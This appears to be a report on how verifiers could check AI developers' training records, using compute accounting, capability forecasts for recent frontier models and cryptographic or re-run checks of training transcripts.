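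Suppose that a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. Writing them takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on them takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is about 1/17,000 of the teacher's training compute. A verifier who added up only the student's operations would have no sign of where its abilities came from.

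It isn't obvious how to correct for this. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. Adding the teacher's full total would be a cautious choice for an upper limit, but it would add the same amount whether the student saw a thousand solutions or a billion. The benefit also depends on how well the two models match. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma student got worse on all kinds of tasks outside mathematics, while the Qwen student improved on some and, on GPQA Diamond, beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

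Even the teacher's total training compute may not be enough to infer a model's capabilities. Ruiloba Portilla describes a loop that would turn test-time compute into training data. A developer could let a model reason for a long time, keep its best answers, train a new model of similar size to produce them more directly, and then repeat the process. The benchmark data can't show whether developers already do this at scale, but the cost of running models has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year on one index.

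### The records each gain would require

The table lists what a verifier would need to know about each source of improvement, beyond the pre-training record.

| Source of improvement | Additional records | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, attempts per task, length limits, pass rates over time and the starting checkpoint | Effects on skills outside the training tasks |
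| Later fine-tuning | Every later version of the model and the examples used | A small change made by someone else who has the model |
| Test-time compute | Tokens, working time, tools and number of attempts per task | Larger budgets or better methods in future use |
| Distillation | The teacher's own training record, the amount of text it wrote and the compute spent on each answer | Outputs from an undeclared teacher |

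The reinforcement learning logs would allow a check on compute. Writing an attempt and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 steps with 8,192 attempts each and a maximum of 16,384 tokens per attempt. For their 14-billion-parameter model, this gives at most

8 × (14 × 10⁹) × (200 × 8,192 × 16,384) ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

A verifier could compare such a figure with hardware data. A separate limit on post-training may also make sense, because it can achieve a lot with little compute. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, that would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, compared with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs in general.

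Better records would improve a verifier's best guess more than its upper limit. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a training run three times, the ceiling varied by only about 2 percentage points. But in an earlier version of their recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A verifier who had fitted the curve before that change and allowed a margin of 2 points would have set the limit 7 points too low. The change required no new data or larger model, and a developer could make it after the verifier had read the record.

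## How forecasts for frontier models have turned out

A forecast for a frontier model tests these methods at full scale, because it is made before anyone knows the result. Developers can forecast from small training runs, as a verifier with a training record would. Outsiders rarely have the record, so they usually assume that scores will keep rising at the same rate over time. Most public forecasts for frontier models use this second method, and very few use training records.

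### GPT-4's loss and coding score

A model as large as GPT-4 is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted a training method that behaved predictably at every scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained smaller models with the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where b is negative and c, like Hoffmann's E, is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results from it. The final loss, measured on the company's own code, was very close to the prediction.

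OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on six groups of problems, sorted by how difficult smaller models had found them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

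A thousandfold extrapolation is much longer than any in the studies of small training runs. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only for problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore can't be used for the problems a verifier would care most about, those that small models never solve.

The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the usual score, which is the average pass rate itself. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another solves one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but converting their average logarithms back to pass rates gives 50% for the first model and about 10% for the second. A verifier relying on an accurate forecast of the average logarithm could therefore greatly underestimate how often a model succeeds.

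Larger models had tended to do worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A verifier who extrapolated from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to fail. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then gets a question in which luck went the other way. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $200 loses $11 on average, so it is a bad bet even for someone who happens to win.

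OpenAI cites this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It published its forecasts together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it also made less successful ones. It withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so no one outside the company can repeat the forecasts.

### Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports small runs that used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. At the speed Meta achieved in the main run, about 400 trillion operations per second on each H100 chip, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 290 chip-days, so many verifiers could repeat it.

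Meta first used the small runs to choose the model's size. Extrapolating from them, it calculated that training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens would make the best use of its compute budget. It then predicted the model's score on ARC-Challenge with a two-step method much like Bhagia's. A straight line related compute to the probability of the correct answers, and an S-shaped curve related that probability to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low.

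The second step extrapolated less far than the first, because Meta also fitted the S-shaped curve to its older Llama 2 models. The strongest model used in the fit was the largest Llama 2, trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Llama 3 used only about 45 times as much compute. Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer, which could have distorted the curve but evidently did little harm on this benchmark.

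ARC-Challenge scores were also easy to forecast. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% a year earlier, so a model of similar strength was likely to be near the top of the curve, where a fairly large error in the first step barely changes the predicted score. Even so, the forecast was too low, and the model would have exceeded an upper limit set at the predicted score.

Meta also found that a gain in a small model did not carry over to a large one. Adding the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks to the last part of pre-training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvements for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. A verifier who assumed the same gain at both sizes would have predicted too high a score for the larger model.

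### The shortage of later forecasts

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are still the best-documented cases, though developers may well make such forecasts for every large run.

Most public information about later models concerns loss. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes someone, apparently on OpenAI's staff, who describes the test loss as predictable but the intelligence that comes with a lower loss as "mysterious". Bu and colleagues' test on Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 was retrospective and did not cover task scores.

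An agreement could require developers to give the verifier a forecast before each large run, along with the small runs it is based on. The verifier would then see the forecasts that failed as well as those that succeeded, and could learn how large a safety margin to use. A developer might deliberately forecast too low, but the small runs would make this easier to detect.

### A forecast for early 2026

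*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well AI agents would perform on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking skills, and RE-Bench tests the engineering work involved in AI research.

They started from the trend in Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best models' ratings had risen in roughly a straight line over time:

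Elo = c × release date + d

An S-shaped curve then converted the rating into a benchmark score. To fit the curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the researchers tested 17 models in a simple setup with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. They called this low elicitation. For high elicitation, they added the best publicly reported results, many of which came from setups designed for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

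| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | – |

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates mainly because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. Dates had also worked better in most of their tests on past data. In these tests, they fitted each method to older models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and predicted the best scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

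| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component of other scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A release date has no effect on a model's ability, but it reflects improving methods as well as growing compute, which gives it an advantage over compute alone as a predictor. The advantage disappears for models behind the frontier. When the researchers predicted the scores of all models, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the release date, probably because small and large models often come out at the same time. A verifier with genuine records could use both compute and date. These comparisons are rough because there were few frontier models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months.

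The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported a score of 80.9% in November 2025, about 6 points below the forecast for January. Pimpale and colleagues had expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027, so a score of 81% at the end of 2025 was well within their uncertainty.

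The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported 77.2% in September 2025, using only a command line and a file editor. That was 23 points above the forecast for January 2026. The setups differed, since Sonnet 4.5 could reason at length before acting. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they made no allowance for such reasoning.

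Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. They thought agents were more likely to reach 90% much later than December 2026 than equally far ahead of it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the model essentially saturated the benchmark. If that means a score of at least 90%, agents reached that level by April 2026, the first month of the range.

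The forecast of 0.73 remains unchecked because there is no comparable RE-Bench score from early 2026. The researchers expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A verifier who wanted a safe upper limit on capability would have had to assume that agents could match experts within six months of the forecast.

### How the trend changed

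Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that predate the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined how that shift affected four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked which best predicted later data.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data could not establish a precise rate.

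Progress on the fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not speed up. Models tested on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a change would have been hard to detect. A verifier who extended the old trends would have underestimated reasoning models on three of the four measures. The training record could have given some warning, because it would have shown that the developer had started using much more reinforcement learning.

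### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen in a fairly straight line. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the line through eight of these models rose by about 13.6 points a year.

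Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its closeness to the line did not mean that Anthropic's best capability had fallen.

Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had accelerated depended heavily on which model was treated as the start of the acceleration. The rate rose by a factor of 1.9 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it changed at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on a single new model and two months of progress, so it is a poor basis for another forecast.

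Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index of hacking skills. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means using a known software weakness to do something unauthorised, such as running an attacker's code. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. A verifier using this trend as an upper limit would have needed a margin of at least seven months, or 13 months to cover the top of Mythos Preview's range.

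Some of the benchmarks had been run on an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and that checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. A verifier who had tested the earlier checkpoint, or forecast the finished model from its scores without allowing for later improvement, would have missed most of the finished model's lead over GPT-5.5.

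### Possible reasons for the jump

Part of the jump in Anthropic's index could come from how Anthropic measured it. A developer may pay more attention to the skills its internal benchmarks test, which would raise its scores there more than elsewhere. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. It scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's public index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. This is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a later model and Anthropic gave it safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

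Measurement is a less convincing explanation for the jump in exploit development. Scores on several benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they could hide a difference between strong models, and newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap clearly. The index required some judgement about these newer benchmarks. For example, ExploitGym contains weaknesses that may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the highest possible score, though any maximum of 50% or more gave much the same result. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview was also much better at developing exploits than earlier models.

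The evidence is less clear for finding software weaknesses in the first place. In May 2026, reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find them, so the count could have risen because people searched more, even if the models were no better at searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

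If most of the jump was real, more compute is a plausible cause. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Mythos Preview, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that the company scaled up or improved its pre-training. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the trend reflects fourfold growth in compute each year, and that this growth accounts for half of the yearly gain of 13.6 points. Each fourfold increase then adds 6.8 points, and a model 5.8 points above the trend line needs only about 3.3 times the compute expected on trend. Even Epoch AI's best outside estimates of training compute are uncertain by close to that factor, so an outsider might not notice the increase, while a verifier with genuine hardware logs would.

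In this case, the jump would surprise only someone who forecast by date. A developer that had fitted a scaling law to its smaller models might have predicted the score quite well. Opus 4.7's return to trend fits this explanation, since the less expensive Opus line would not benefit from a larger training run for Mythos.

Better methods could also have produced the jump. Anthropic attributed it to human research but did not publish the details. Methods that were easy to apply to other models might have improved Opus 4.7 too, but the two models were announced only nine days apart, so Opus 4.7's training may have been too far along to use them. Anthropic could also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case its place on the trend would be weak evidence of how well it would have done without them.

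The public evidence supports a real advance in exploit development but doesn't show how much of it came from more compute and how much from new methods. A verifier would see extra compute in an accurate training record and raise the forecast. A new method might appear in the record as an unfamiliar setting or training stage, but the verifier would have no earlier models from which to estimate its effect.

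### Gemini 4 Argon

A few months later, in September 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, which also scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. The index had been rising at a steady rate until then. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, reports that Google DeepMind attributed Argon's higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

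Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an outside measure of Argon's improvement over earlier Gemini models. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more than seven months older, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored about 41, so the gain was 23 points or about 12, depending on the comparison. Argon also generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000, so some of Argon's performance may depend on heavy test-time compute.

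Another possible cause is that AI systems are speeding up their own development, which could make past trends less reliable for forecasting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some of the work. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

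By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was giving AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may differ because they cover different periods or because AI can help a great deal without yet changing the overall pace. A training record for Argon would let a verifier check how much the compute had grown, but it would reveal much less about whether people or AI came up with the improvements to the recipe.

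## Checking that the records are true

The forecasts described so far rely on the developer to fill in the record honestly, and a developer that was breaking an agreement would have good reason to lie. A verifier can check a record by repeating small parts of the training and comparing the results with what the developer declared. The verifier needs computing power to do this, but doesn't need an AI as capable as the one under inspection. Researchers have tested such checks on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, roughly 1/500 of Kimi K2's size.

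### Snapshots, transcripts and re-runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that several later ones build on. It links the developer's written record to physical evidence from the chips:

1. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. It does so at random times, so the developer can't swap in other numbers beforehand. The chip stores a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code that changes completely if anything in the snapshot changes. The developer keeps the snapshot itself.
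2. The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the chips, look for tampering and collect the hashes. The developer must then produce the transcript of the run that each snapshot came from.
4. The verifier re-runs some segments of the transcript, starting from one checkpoint, training on the declared data with the declared settings, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

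Re-running a segment only requires arithmetic, so a verifier with suitable chips can repeat a training step for a model far more capable than any AI the verifier has. The verifier doesn't have to judge the model's answers or worry about sandbagging.

To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit suggests doing the re-runs on a chip cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would receive only hashes of the transcript and the result of each check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-runs of this kind could verify practically every property of a training run. The same cluster could also test the finished model, or calculate proxy metrics from its checkpoints.

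The higher an agreement sets its limit on training compute, the fewer chips inspectors have to examine, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, each of which takes a snapshot every ten days on average. If the limit were 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below K2's total, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days. If it were about 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

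Shavit presents this as a high-level design with several unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that logging on individual chips is one to five years away.

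### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction q of the segments in a transcript are false and the verifier re-runs n segments at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so 300 checks give the same assurance for a very long run. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a false segment, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

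This calculation assumes that the developer commits to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier will pick, and can't predict the choice. It also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that happened only half the time, the verifier would need about 600 checks. Finally, it assumes that honest segments always pass. If one in 1,000 failed because of a hardware fault, 300 checks would raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

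How much training the verifier must repeat depends on how long the segments are. If Moonshot had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints during K2's 231,000 steps, re-running 300 segments would mean repeating 30% of the training. Re-running 300 single steps would repeat only 0.13%, but the verifier would need the exact state of the model before each one. At two bytes per parameter, K2 takes up about 2 terabytes, so saving every step would require almost half a million terabytes. To avoid storing this much, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest that the developer could retrain a segment chosen by the verifier and save more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the request until the remaining piece is small enough to check.

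Random checks are weakest against small changes. One percent of K2's training data is 155 billion tokens, but the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only 305 million, which is fewer than five of K2's training steps. A verifier would have to repeat about 45% of the run to have a 95% chance of re-running at least one of five false steps.

### Proof of training data

A dishonest developer might also try to forge a second transcript in which harmless data produces the same model. Choi and colleagues define proof-of-training-data as a procedure that an honest developer will very probably pass and a developer who declares the wrong dataset will very probably fail. The procedure has to work even if a dishonest developer uses more compute for the forgery than for the original training.

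The first defence against false records is to make the random choices in training depend on the data. The developer combines the hashes of all the data into a seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both completely, so the developer can't easily work backwards from a finished model to a harmless dataset that would have produced it.

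The second defence uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a passage d and a checkpoint W,

Memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This should jump between the checkpoints before and after the segment that contains d, then gradually decline. A verifier can check for this jump using 1% of the data in each segment. Because the model only has to process the text, the check adds about 1.3% to the compute of the original training, not counting any re-runs.

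Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The jump was clearer in larger models. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs or included invented intermediate checkpoints. They could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

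Undeclared extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test for memorisation. Re-running the affected segment revealed the extra data even when it made up only 5% of the segment. However, this method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data and nobody can fix the order in advance.

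Baker and colleagues list further checks that would make forgery harder. For example, a verifier could use the forecasting methods to test whether the checkpoints' performance follows a scaling law. The verifier would also need to inspect the training code, because the code could load precomputed parameters instead of training them.

### Results that differ slightly between runs

Even an honest re-run may not reproduce the declared parameters exactly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. *Hawkeye* (2026), which describes a way for an auditor to reproduce a GPU's results on an ordinary processor, notes that the same computation can give different numbers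 even on the same hardware.

These differences grow as training continues, so verifiers compare short segments. *SciCheck* (2026) takes this approach, since a few steps are reproducible apart from rounding noise. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

Error = ‖W′ − W‖ / average of ‖W′ − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the declared checkpoint at the end, W′ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. If the parameters moved by 10 units during the segment and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts errors below a tolerance based on repeated honest runs.

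A tolerance also leaves room for small deliberate changes, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge their method can't detect. Donoway and colleagues found that changing as few as 10 to 100 parameters can greatly improve a model's performance. Nobody has tested whether changes like these would fall within a realistic tolerance.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every operation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026) report that this added 1.6–8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Some ways of dividing a large model between chips would add much more. Hardware faults would still cause errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors. A verifier could mistake these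 for cheating, or a cheating developer could use them as an excuse.

### A working system at small scale

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that records a fingerprint of the model's parameters at every training step and re-runs 1% of the steps. To make the fingerprint, the system combines the parameters in fixed random proportions and hashes the result. An undeclared change must then either alter the fingerprint or affect so many parameters that a re-run is likely to expose it. Each entry also depends on the one before it, so a developer can't rewrite an earlier entry undetected.

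They tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it made training at most 19% longer and increased memory use by at most 11%. When data was added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected the change with near certainty. It detected added data much better than Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did.

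*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed proving that a model had not trained on particular data as an unsolved problem. The new system can do this for a specific text, but a hash matches only identical text, so a rephrased version would presumably go undetected.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to make research results trustworthy, and a state would be a more capable opponent. The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and it assumes the developer can't alter or imitate that program. The tests were also tiny by frontier standards. The overhead measurements covered 100 million tokens, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP for the largest model, which is less than a millionth of K2's training compute.

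### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could prove that a declared training step turned parameters with one hash into parameters with another hash, without showing anyone the parameters, the data or the model's design. The verifier would only need to check a short proof, so they would not have to agree with the developer on a computing cluster they both trust.

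The main obstacle to proving a training run has been the compute required. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Existing systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint in June 2026 that they expect to avoid both problems. During training, the developer would publish hashes of the intermediate results, and separate devices would hash the traffic between machines. The verifier would later choose a step and some of its results at random. The developer would re-run that step on ordinary chips and prove that the chosen results were correct and matched the published hashes. If 1% of the entries in a table of results were wrong, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the error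 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula as for sampling segments.

The proofs could also enforce a limit on compute. Each would include a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t

and the developer could not produce a valid proof for a step that took F above the declared maximum.

The blueprint estimates that training a model like Llama 3.1 405B would cost 2–10% more, mostly because the training must be exactly repeatable. This excludes the cost of generating the proofs. At the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, and proving 300 steps would take about 8% as much chip time as Llama's training did. They expect verification to cost only a fraction of a percent of the training budget, presumably because most checks would cover just part of a step.

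These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass of a language model in the arithmetic that chips use, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. The blueprint also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would not yet work for Kimi K2, for reinforcement learning or for training across several sites.

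| Design | What exists | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit: chip snapshots and transcripts | Design | – |
| Choi and colleagues: proof-of-training-data | Experiments | 1 billion parameters |
| Liu and Sharma: fingerprints and re-runs | Working system | 2 billion parameters |
| zkLLM: zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | Working system | 13 billion parameters, one pass in under 15 minutes |
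| VeriLoRA: zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Working system | 13 billion parameters, one step in about 250 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: zero-knowledge proof of pre-training | Design with cost estimates | – |

### Several layers of evidence

Because any one of these methods might fail, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification. The first relies on security features inside AI chips. The second uses devices that record samples of the data passing between chips, and the third combines re-runs with sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

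If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, together they would detect it 87.5% of the time. But a cheating developer needs to defeat only one part of the verification, such as the check for undeclared computing, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and large AI projects typically have hundreds of employees who might report a violation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations.

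### Total compute or individual workloads

Proposals differ on whether a verifier needs evidence about each workload (a training run or other computing job) or can rely on totals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute to the US government twice a year. These reports would require only billing and usage records. They would be enough to enforce a cap on how much compute a customer may buy, as long as cloud companies shared information about the customers they have in common.

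A customer's total compute shows little about how they used it. A total of 10²⁴ FLOP could come from one large training run, a thousand small experiments or the everyday use of a finished model. Checking compliance with rules about training data or reinforcement learning requires evidence about individual workloads, as does inferring a model's capabilities from its training record.

Totals are still useful for showing that nothing is missing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a certain limit. The developer would verify every workload in its data centres and show that the workloads together account for the data centres' full capacity. In this scheme, the total is only as reliable as the evidence about each workload.

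The accounting is also imprecise, because chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work. A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. Its declared work would fill a month if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. If they reached 50%, the work would take only 80% of the month, leaving time for another 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times K2's training compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume chips run at a high percentage of peak speed. Honest developers with less efficient software might then be unable to account for all their chips' time, so the verifier would also need a realistic estimate of achievable speeds.

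*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes checking what leaves the computers instead. All network traffic would pass through a device that records hashes of it. The developer would have to show that a randomly chosen output is what a permitted computation would have produced from the recorded inputs. The more accurately that computation predicts the output, the less data from undeclared work the developer could hide in it. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype.

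## Training compute as an upper limit, and how fast the limit loosens

Compute is one of the easiest parts of a training record to check, and several laws already use it as a proxy for capability. An agreement could use it as an upper limit by assuming that a model trained with less than a certain amount can't exceed a certain level of capability. But developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so a fixed amount allows stronger models every year. The main estimates of this improvement range from about 3 times to about 60 times a year.

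### Compute thresholds in current rules

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of exceeding it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public transparency reports and reports of safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
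| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Duty to notify the government and share safety test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | 10²⁶ in the July 2026 version | Transparency and incident reports | Not law |
| MIRI's treaty proposal | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Prohibition | Not adopted |

Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below every general threshold in the table except MIRI's.

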